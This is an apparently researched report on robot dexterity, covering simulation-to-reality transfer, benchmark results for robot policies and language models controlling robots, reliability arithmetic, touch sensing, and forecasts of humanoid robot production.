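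Measurements can be ambiguous. A block may be hard to push because it is heavy or because it is rough, and its motion may not show which. If the simulator's equations are themselves wrong, engineers can train a neural network to predict and correct the errors, as drone researchers have done for aerodynamic forces in fast flight.

**Domain randomization.** Instead of looking for the one correct set of physical values, developers train the policy on many different sets:

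π* = argmax_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [J(π, ξ)]

Each ξ is one combination of settings, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting, and p(ξ) is the distribution developers draw it from. E is the average over those draws. Developers train the robot to find the policy π* with the best average score, hoping that the real world resembles some of the simulated ones.

If friction in the glass example varied between 0.3 and 0.9, a policy could learn to press with 4.9 newtons every time. That would hold the glass but might crush something softer. A policy with memory could grip gently at first and tighten when it detects slipping. OpenAI saw signs of such adaptation in its Rubik's cube project. In simulation, its policy took about 1.6 seconds longer to flip the cube the first time than later, and it slowed down again when researchers changed the physics partway through.

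In **teacher-student training**, developers first train a "teacher" policy using information that a simulator has but a real robot lacks, such as the exact position of a half-hidden object. They then train a "student" to choose the same actions using only cameras and joint sensors. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), the student attempted the task in simulation while the teacher supplied the right action for each situation the student got into. The student therefore also learned to recover from its own mistakes.

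*DEXTERA* (2026) found that adding a few real demonstrations to simulated training data raised the average success rate of π0.5, a robot-control model, on real robots from 56.5% to 67.5% across six combinations of task and robot. Some skills need very little real data. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a robotic hand that practised spinning a pen in simulation, then learned from fewer than 50 real recordings and could spin more than ten pen-like objects.

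**Learned world models.** A world model used as a simulator learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after a given action, so nobody has to write down the physics. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes two uses: training a policy by reinforcement learning inside the predicted video, and letting a robot compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one.

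*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) argues that video world models can represent soft objects better than conventional simulators. However, small errors build up over a long prediction. A robot that practised folding paper in one of Dong and colleagues' video models would also train on paper that folds wrongly.

### Legs, drones and a Rubik's cube

Training in simulation has worked best for movement. Aljalbout and colleagues describe four-legged robots that learned in simulation to cross difficult terrain, as well as drones that beat human champions at racing. ByteDance's researchers say the method has led to widespread industrial use of walking robots.

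A flying drone touches nothing, and the main forces on it come from its propellers, which engineers can measure in advance. A walking robot touches the ground, but usually with the same few feet, whereas a robot hand has many points of contact.

OpenAI's use of a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube was an early and famous success, but it also showed how large the gap between simulation and reality could be. OpenAI started working on the problem in May 2017 and solved it in simulation that July. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), solving it with a real hand took until October 2019.

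Even then the robot was unreliable. The accompanying paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), reports that in ten trials the best policy completed a 15-rotation sequence 60% of the time and a 26-rotation one 20% of the time. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and zero.

The paper also compares the same policies in simulation and on the real hand, using the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions. Each policy had 500 simulated trials and ten real ones, each capped at 50 successes.

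| How OpenAI chose the range of physical settings | Average successes, simulated | Average successes, real |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The automatic method started with a single set of values and widened the range whenever the policy did well enough. The first two policies did almost equally well in simulation, but one did about five times as well as the other on the real hand.

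Randomization also reduced the vision system's error in locating a real Rubik's cube from 69 mm to 6.5 mm. Without randomization, the system's error in simulation had been only 3 mm.

### Grippers and hands in 2026

The best evidence that simulation can train a robot with an ordinary gripper comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. *MolmoB0T* (2026) presents MolmoBot, a policy that started from a vision-language model and then learned from simulated demonstrations, with no real robot data. In 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects, it succeeded 79.2% of the time. A version of π0.5 adapted to the same type of robot succeeded 39.2% of the time, even though its training included more than 10,000 hours of real data.

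The comparison favours MolmoBot somewhat, because Ai2 designed its simulated data around these kinds of tasks. But the researchers also trained a model with the older π0 design on simulated data alone. It did much better than π0 itself, so the simulated data helped.

This result counts against the view in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review that simulations are useful only after they are calibrated with extensive real-world data. It also counts against Levine's expectation that simulation becomes useful only after a model has learned from real robots. Both could still be right about harder tasks, since Ai2 left out soft objects and tasks with complex contact.

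Several groups have tried many-fingered hands. The robot in *MoDex* (2026) had to grasp two objects with one hand. In *HANDFUL* (2026), the hand had to keep hold of one object while doing something else, such as pressing a button. *Demo2Skill* (2026) and *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) started from a short video of a person and rebuilt the task in simulation. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tested turning a cube within the hand, as did ByteDance.

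| Source | Task | Real trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoB0T* | Pick and place with a gripper | 120 | 79% |
| *MolmoB0T* | Pull open a door | 9 | 2 successes, with some hardware faults |
| *DexFormer 2.0* | Grasp an object and drop it in a basket | 25 | 68% |
| *MoDex* | Grasp two objects | 20 per pair of objects | 55% close together, 45.5% apart |
| *HANDFUL* | Hold one object and do a second task | 15 per task | 27% to 67% |
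| *Demo2Skill* | Pick and place | 11 | 8 successes |
| *Demo2Skill* | Two-handed task | 11 | 5 successes |
| *Demo2Skill* | Move an object within the hand | 11 | 6 successes |
| *Video2Sim2Real* | Seven hand tasks | 10 starting positions per task | 96% |
| *Closing the Reality Gap* | Turn a cube within the hand | 10 | 25.1 quarter turns in a row, on average |
| *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation* | Turn a cube within the hand | 10 | 2.0 successes in a row, on average |

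Many of these samples are too small for precise conclusions. For example, six successes in 11 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83% for the true success rate.

The training method can matter as much as the task. *Video2Sim2Real* reports a 96% success rate on seven tasks. On the same tasks, three simpler methods succeeded in 16 of 35, 2 of 35 and 1 of 33 trials. If a skill trained in simulation fails on a real robot, that is therefore only weak evidence that the task can't be learned in simulation.

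The two cube results differ even more. ByteDance's cube always turned about the same axis and contained a sensor that reported its orientation, which made the task easier. When the researchers removed all information about contact, ByteDance's average fell from 25.1 quarter turns to 1.1.

This supports Brooks's claim that dexterity depends on touch but weakens his argument that robots can't get the touch data. ByteDance simulated 120 touch sensors on each fingertip by calculating how far each one pressed into the cube, so its policy learned to use touch without any human recordings. But the simulation was crude and left out sideways forces on the skin, which help people notice when something is slipping.

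Skills for handling soft and irregular objects remain harder to transfer to real robots. *Scalable Dexterous Robot Learning with AR-based Remote Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) reports that success at grasping a soft ball and a drill was lower in 50 real trials than in simulation, while success with bottles barely changed. The simulator used very coarse shapes and did not model how the ball's surface deforms.

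### Whether a simulator can predict real success

Researchers can also run the same policies in simulation and on real robots and calculate the correlation r between the two sets of scores. An r of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Recent papers report high correlations between policies' scores in simulation and their scores on real robots. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, though with only three policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four types of policy. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a video world model instead of a physics simulator and found a correlation of 0.989 between the simulated scores of eight policies and their scores on a leaderboard of real-world tests.

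Success rates in simulation and reality can be highly correlated and still far apart. If three policies succeeded 90%, 60% and 30% of the time in simulation but 45%, 30% and 15% in reality, r would be exactly 1 even though each policy succeeded half as often in reality. In *DREAM*, the simulator ranked the policies correctly but underestimated how often they would succeed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that simulated and real results often disagree on individual trials. A simulator may therefore identify the better of two policies without predicting whether a particular grasp will hold.

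The average scores of the seven policies that OpenAI tested on the block in 2019 give a correlation of only about 0.69. The newer simulators may be better, but their tests were also easier. They mostly used policies that had learned from demonstrations, on tasks such as putting a block in a bowl. OpenAI's policies had learned by trial and error in simulation, so they could have learned to exploit its errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that world models may misjudge a policy that does something unfamiliar or exploits a flaw in the model.

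### An engineering problem or a lasting obstacle

Ai2's researchers think the main obstacle is a shortage of large and varied simulations, which more work and computing power can fix. Their robot got better at picking up real objects as they increased the simulated demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000. OpenAI's block-turning results also improved, from 1.4 to 32.0 successes on the real hand, as its automatic method widened the range of physical settings in simulation. But when Ai2 added more types of object, results improved in simulation but soon stopped improving on the real robot, and adding more rooms had little effect in either.

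*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) gives reasons for the more pessimistic view. Developers can often correct errors in a robot's shape or calibration, but errors in friction, deformation and motor delay are harder to remove. For example, the developers of the robot that averaged only two successes with the cube had measured their hardware carefully and used domain randomization, but still found a large gap between simulation and reality.

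Both views are partly right, because a simulator's errors come from both approximations and missing information. More computing power can reduce the errors from approximations, for example by allowing the time step to be halved, which roughly doubles the computation. But it can't supply missing information, such as how slippery a particular wet plate is, so the robot has to find that out when it touches the plate. Researchers don't yet know whether practice on thousands of simulated plates can teach a robot to do this before the plate falls.

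If robots can learn dexterity in simulation, it will improve with computing power and better software, both of which AI researchers could speed up. That would make Levine's dates more likely, or those of forecasters who expect robots soon after AI can do research. If they can't, progress will depend on better sensors and practice with real objects, which take longer.

### An experiment to separate the two views

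Ai2 has already done part of the necessary experiment by varying the amount of simulated training and testing the results on a real robot. The next step would be to repeat it with harder kinds of contact:

1. Choose three tasks for the same robot hand, such as lifting a wooden block, turning a key and folding a damp cloth.
2. Train policies for each task entirely in simulation, using 1, 10 and 100 times as much computing power for more accurate physics and more varied practice.
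3. Test every policy in simulation and in at least 200 real trials, enough to measure a success rate to within about seven percentage points.
4. Replay the real robot's commands in the simulator to see whether the motions diverge when the hand makes contact.

If the gap shrank at a similar rate for all three tasks, the engineering view would be much stronger. If performance on the key and cloth tasks kept improving in simulation but stopped improving in reality, contact would probably be the obstacle, especially if the replayed motions diverged at the moment of contact.

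Researchers could then give the policies that had stopped improving either better touch sensors or an hour of practice on a real robot. If better sensors got them improving again, the robot had lacked information about what it was holding, as Brooks would expect. If an hour of practice did, the remaining gap would take little practice to close, and Levine's working robots could close it on the job.

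## What robots can do with their hands, and how reliably

Robots can already handle objects reliably enough to be worth paying for, as long as someone controls what the objects are and where they are. In early 2026, warehouse robots picked up goods successfully more than 99% of the time. Robots attempting a set of difficult everyday chores succeeded about half the time, and no robot could assemble a piece of furniture.

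General-purpose AI models have made robots much better at working out what to do in unfamiliar situations since September 2026, when researchers found that GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. The models have helped less with physical contact with objects, where a robot may have to change its grip within a few hundredths of a second.

### Fourteen tasks, five grades

In February 2026 Epoch AI graded robots on 14 tasks. For each task it assessed the robot that did best, humanoid or not, on how often it succeeds, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs and whether it can handle new objects and places. Epoch AI based the grades on companies' videos and figures, research papers and interviews with roboticists, and didn't test the robots itself.

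| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold laundry; tidy a bedroom |
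| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value that meets safety and quality standards | Pick items of varying weight and fragility; manoeuvre underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the eleven handling tasks had.

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks items in a warehouse area closed to people, handles goods as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle something. Based on interviews, Epoch AI puts the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. A robot that picks 500 items an hour would fail about five times an hour at 99%, but only once every two hours at 99.9%.

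Folding napkins is harder because cloth changes shape, but Dyna Robotics' DYNA-1 folded more than 850 of them in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. About five folds failed, none of which stopped the robot. Dyna put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would need about a minute, so either the fold was elaborate or Dyna overstated the robot's relative speed. Dyna's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check.

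Robots were much less reliable at the "robot Olympics" tasks. Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% and average progress of 72% through each task. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way through on average.

Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. It handled one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

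The setting affected the grades as much as the difficulty of the movement did. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Connecting cables inside a PC takes similar skill, but the robot has to work in a cramped case with a poor view of the sockets, and no robot had attempted the full task.

The ratings also depend on how each task is defined. Ambi Robotics' machines had already sorted more than 100 million parcels, yet package sorting was rated only "validated in lab". Epoch AI's version of the task also requires the robot to turn and spread out different kinds of package, and to perform well enough to replace the worker at that position.

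#### Transfer and speed

Epoch AI considers transfer to new tasks and settings the main obstacle to wider use. In most demonstrations, developers had trained the robot on one task in one setting. The exceptions were folding laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company's π0.5 model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied new homes almost as well as a model trained in those homes.

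A new home may be one of the easier changes for a robot, though. Epoch AI found no tests of robots facing familiar objects in unfamiliar states, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it.

Robots' speed varied widely. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appeared to unload heavy boxes faster than people do. Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. A slow robot can still be useful for folding clothes while the owner is out, but it is much less useful for cooking, because an egg keeps frying while the robot computes its next move.

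### Why a good video proves little

Most robot videos show a success, and viewers rarely learn how many attempts came before it. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

Epoch AI singled out a one-hour uncut recording of Figure's humanoid sorting packages, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The recording also showed that the robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. Edited clips can hide how slow a robot is. SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case varies in playback speed, and companies have sped up some tidying videos as much as tenfold.

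People can also help in ways the camera doesn't show. Someone has to reset the scene between attempts, and if the objects always go back to the same spot, the robot may need to learn only one movement. In demonstrations of the cooking robot Zippy, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. The company 1X showed its humanoid Neo watering plants, but Epoch AI thought the robot was probably not acting autonomously.

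Robots can still get remote help from people when they move from filmed demonstrations to commercial work. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders for its customers says that newer versions have raised success rates and caused "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", which means people still have to step in.

The hardest problem to spot in a video is that the robot was trained on the same objects it is shown handling. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Epoch AI that the company had trained it on those locks. It might fail on other locks. A less tidy starting point can also lower a robot's success rate. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an "easy" version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but 40% of the time on a "messy" version even after 3,000.

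A few trials reveal little about a robot's reliability, even if they are all reported honestly. After n successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty straight successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in ten. To show 99.9% reliability, a robot would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Dyna's 200,000 towels are therefore more informative than most laboratory results, although they cover only one very uniform kind of object.

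### Tests that developers don't control

RoboArena, a project run by several universities, tests robot policies in a way that is hard for developers to prepare for. An evaluator chooses any task and scene, runs two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which, and judges which did better. RoboArena combines the results into ratings like those of chess players. The first round, in 2025, had more than 600 comparisons of seven policies at seven institutions.

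Ratings rank policies but don't measure how often they succeed. NVIDIA's RoboLab, a benchmark in simulation, reports success rates as well as rankings, and its rankings agree closely with RoboArena's. On one group of RoboLab tasks, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 trials, or 6.4%, and on another in 1 of 220. Models from the same family cleared tables and folded laundry in Physical Intelligence's own tests. Simulation probably accounts for some of the gap, but the results also suggest that a general-purpose model's success on tasks its makers prepared it for is a poor guide to its success on others.

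Toyota Research Institute compared pretrained and single-task models in blind, randomised trials, so the people running them couldn't favour either kind. The results support pretraining but don't show that either kind of model was reliable enough to sell.

Long household jobs also proved difficult. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge included 50 of them in simulation and supplied 10,000 demonstrations to learn from. The winning team scored about 26%, including credit for partly finished jobs.

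Tests can also make robots look worse than they are. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that benchmarks' usual limits on the number of steps significantly understated what GPT-6 Astra could do. A slow, careful robot that would eventually finish counts as a failure if the test ends first, which is reasonable when speed matters but misleading as a measure of what the robot is able to do.

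### What changed in late 2026

Before GPT-6 Astra, language models were poor at moving robot arms. When Anthropic gave earlier models low-level control of an arm, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of manipulation tasks.

Scores on the benchmark introduced in *RoboDojo* (2026) rose quickly in late 2026. The benchmark tests policies in simulation and on real robots, and its tasks include precise insertion and eight that combine familiar skills with unfamiliar instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time across 42 of the tasks, beating 40 publicly available policies, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9% in simulation, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, as 易 reports.

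Real robots have also improved, though from lower success rates. In the Ember-0 test, run by the robotics infrastructure company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. With 480 trials, the margin of error is only about four or five percentage points. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot and to spread out a crumpled T-shirt. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

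But a week after those results, *Robots' Last Exam* opened to the public with ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical control, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

The two results are more consistent than they seem. If a job consists of five tasks as hard as those in Ember-0, a robot that succeeds at each one 41.2% of the time will finish the whole job about 1% of the time (0.412⁵).

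In Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only its notes and code from them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and they did almost as badly at loading dishes.

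Developers of dedicated robot models have also made progress. Epoch AI wrote in February that harder tasks still required fine-tuning for the best results. In April Physical Intelligence reported that π0.7 matched the company's fine-tuned specialist models on a wide range of tasks, including making espresso. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 95% after five demonstrations of each task, though 易 cautions that the figure depends on the test conditions.

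These results affect Epoch AI's February grades unevenly:

| Task | Grade in February | Later result | Has the verdict changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | π0.7 folded with arms for which it had no laundry recordings | Better transfer, but this is not commercial use |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits in lab | DYNA-2 scored 90% at turning a key in a lockbox | More reliable, with transfer to other locks still to show |
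| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | GR00T 2 learned tasks from five demonstrations; π0.7 used an air fryer with coaching | Learning from few examples is closer, whole recipes are not |
| Sort packages | Validated in lab | Humanoids sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success | Close to a pilot, though with different objects |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Language models racked five dishes in 90 simulated attempts | No |

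Furniture assembly and cabling inside a PC have no newer results to match these, so their February grades stand.

#### Thinking time

The new language models are extremely slow at controlling robots. In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulated robot could walk only because the researchers paused the physics during each call, and a real robot would have fallen over while waiting.

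Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's real-robot test, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

One way to avoid the delay is to have the model write the robot's program beforehand. A research team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 develop programs for eight tasks, and a two-armed robot then ran them without the model. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.1%. The drawback is that the program has to be written in advance to handle whatever might go wrong.

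Another approach is to pair a language model with a faster model. Galbot combined GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 and scored 48% on a subset of RoboDojo. Astra corrected the target and positioned the hand, and π0.5 carried out the movement.

### From one step to a whole job

Small failure rates at each step add up over a long job. If failures are independent and the robot never recovers from one, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, where p is its chance of success at each step.

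The research group METR compares AI systems by the length of task they complete half the time. If length is counted in steps, and each step succeeds or fails independently, a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps can complete a task of about 14 steps half the time. At 99% the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Making failures ten times rarer therefore lets a robot take on tasks roughly ten times as long.

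People are not perfect at each step either, but they notice most of their mistakes and fix them. If a robot can put right a fraction r of its failures, each step succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × r

and the chance of finishing 20 steps changes as follows:

| Success per step | No recovery | Fixes half its failures | Fixes 80% of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
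| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.6% |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and fixes 80% of its failures completes as many steps as one that gets each step right 99% of the time and fixes none. Teaching a robot to recover from its failures can therefore improve it as much as making them five times rarer.

Language models may help robots most in recovering from failures, because recovery requires noticing that something unexpected has happened and thinking of another way. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* describes GPT-6 Astra revising its judgement of where things were after seeing a movement go wrong, though only in selected attempts.

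新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* shows how much reliability depends on whether the model has a record of its own actions. In one simulated test, a robot with a record of its earlier moves put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the record, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

Some mistakes can't be fixed by trying again. If one failure in five breaks a plate or spills a drink, the robot can fix at most 80% of its failures, however many tries it gets. Failures also tend to share a cause. A robot that dropped a wine glass because its cameras couldn't make out the rim will probably drop the next one too, so another try is unlikely to help.

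Recovery also takes time, and the attempt to recover is sometimes dangerous. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* stopped its trials on a real robot because of unsafe movements. For a robot working near people, avoiding rare violent movements matters more than slightly raising the average success rate.

### What touch adds

Human fingertips are very good sensors. According to Brooks's 2025 essay on dexterity, the hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Of the four kinds of receptor, some keep responding to steady pressure or stretching of the skin, while others respond mainly to changes, such as first contact, vibration or the start of a slip.

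People use this information without noticing. They hold a glass only a little more tightly than they need to, and tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second when it starts to slide. People whose fingertips have been numbed for an experiment take several times as long to pick up and strike a match, even though they can still see it.

Most robots sense far less. Many use simple two-fingered grippers and rely on cameras, sometimes along with measurements of motor current, which rises when the fingers meet resistance. Figure said in October 2025 that the fingertips of its latest humanoid could detect a force equal to the weight of three grams. That is very sensitive, but a hand must also detect where the contact is, which way the object is pulling and whether it has begun to slip.

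According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 robot Olympics challenges within months, although Holson had expected them to take years. These results already count against Brooks's strongest claim, that robots can't learn dexterous tasks from vision alone.

Other results support a weaker claim, that robots need touch to be fast and reliable. Amazon introduced Vulcan, one of the best examples of reliable handling, as its first robot with a sense of touch. ByteDance's cube-turning hand could do very little without information about contact.

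Robots guided by AI models drop objects partly because the models respond too slowly. 易 says a robot has to correct its grip 20 to 100 times a second to catch a slipping object, while Claude Fable 5.2 updates its plan only once or twice a second. A 300-gram glass gripped slightly too loosely could slide about 25 cm in half a second, far enough to leave the robot's fingers before the model issued its next instruction. In one real-robot test, an arm guided by a language model dropped or misplaced board game pieces 14 times.

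The language model itself may not need a sense of touch. A small, fast controller in the hand could tighten the grip while the larger model selects what to pick up, much as human reflexes act before conscious thought. But the controller would still need touch sensors, or some good substitute, to detect that the object was slipping.

Researchers have begun testing whether general-purpose models can use touch data. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) examines GPT-6 Astra's understanding of touch, perception of depth and ability to learn from examples. The quality of touch data is still a problem. 机器之心's *CoRL 2026重磅开源！Sharpa世界联觉模型实现真实扰动鲁棒手内操作* (2026) says that robots turning objects in the hand have often relied on familiar objects, fixed starting positions or ideal sensors. It presents a system designed to handle sparse touch signals, unfamiliar objects and outside disturbances.

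A robot's hands also limit what better software can do. Physical Intelligence's gripper couldn't peel an orange without a tool, and no amount of training would have changed that. Fingers with many joints could do more, but they are harder to control. Language models were clearly weak at controlling them in RoboColiseum, the simulated test that 新智元 describes.

Benchmarks have given this problem little attention. Earlier ones mostly used grippers, according to 机器之心's *清华团队构建HandsOn灵巧操作基准，66项任务全方位评测机器人双手能力* (2026), so researchers at Tsinghua University built HandsOn, a benchmark with 66 tasks for robot hands. Until such tests have a longer history, the rapid gains of late 2026 are mainly evidence about grippers rather than the hands that Brooks's forecast is about.

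### How the same results lead to different dates

Playground shows how much a forecast can depend on which months it extrapolates. Its index rates policies by how likely they are to outscore one another on the same benchmark. The leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the faster pace lasts another year, Playground projects that the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, taking about three minutes and costing $12 per task. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter of them.

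GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1, but this doesn't make it 100 times as capable, because a system that reliably won by a small margin would also have very high odds. Playground's count of nearly solved tasks, meaning those the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, is easier to interpret. The share of such tasks on five benchmarks rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

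An 80% success rate is still far below what most jobs require. Suppose a robot fails on 5% of the objects it handles, and a restaurant needs that to be 0.1%. The failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 50, which takes between five and six halvings. On Ember-0, the failure rate fell from 80.4% to 58.8% in two months, a pace that would halve it every four and a half months. At that pace, the robot would meet the restaurant's standard in early 2029. If each halving took three years, it would meet the standard in about 2043.

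Forecasters disagree about which pace is more realistic partly because they expect different failures to remain. On RoboColiseum, language models clearly beat the specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a hint to hold it by the handles.

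Someone who shares Brooks's view can conclude that language models are removing the failures caused by poor understanding, and that progress will slow once most of the remaining failures come from slips and badly judged forces. Someone closer to Levine can answer that the pot task required only a hint. Playground also found that performance on precise tasks had started to improve rapidly after a year with no measurable progress. Its estimate of the leading policy's odds on these tasks rose 21-fold in three months.

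Researchers who know the systems well draw opposite conclusions from them. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) quotes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, who finds it "totally possible" that one large model could both reason and move a robot very well. It also quotes Zeyu Shen of Princeton, who says Astra won't "just take over everything" because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. Even if they agreed on every benchmark score, they could still disagree about how soon faster chips and smaller models will remove these limits.

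Whether capable robots will arrive soon after AI can do research depends partly on where the recent gains in robotics came from. Playground found that a language model's skill with robots mostly follows its skill at coding, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models. To the extent that coding skill explains the gains, robots should keep improving as coding models do. It doesn't explain all of them, because GPT-6.2 Astra's robotics rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of winning.

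Playground believes AI companies have started training their models specifically to control robots, although the public results can't confirm this. If so, the jump since September may be partly a one-time gain from applying an existing method to a neglected skill. It would also mean the largest AI companies, which have far more money and computing power than most robotics firms, have begun to work directly on robot control.

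## How fast robots could be built, and whether AI would speed it up

A company with a good robot-control model could copy it to a million robots in a day, but only after manufacturers had built the robots. Manufacturers will ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026. They would have built a billion by about 2040 if annual output doubled every year, or by about 2063 if it doubled every three years.

Forecasters could therefore agree on when robots become capable and still differ by more than 20 years on when robots become common. They also disagree about how far advanced AI would speed up production. Most economists expect even very capable AI to raise growth only modestly, while some researchers think an automated industry could double its output every year or faster.

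### What factories make now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type factories made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
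| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Better software won't turn most of these machines into general-purpose workers. The wheeled robots, for example, are mostly vacuum cleaners, which have no arms.

Robot arms could benefit sooner, and factories already have many of them. The standard statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% from the year before, and had 5 million in operation. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) puts China's installations at 354,000, up 20%. These figures imply that installations in the rest of the world barely grew. IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029. At those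 rates, it would double every 7 to 14 years.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies are selling. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the worldwide total at about 19,100, and Counterpoint Research (2026) puts it at just over 22,000. The research firm IDC counted almost 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). But Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed China alone shipped more than 40,000. The counts probably differ in which machines they treat as humanoids and whether they include prototypes and robots that companies built for their own use.

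Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint has since put third-quarter humanoid robot shipments at more than 16,000, which brings its total for the year so far to over 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the full-year total will be about 54,000.

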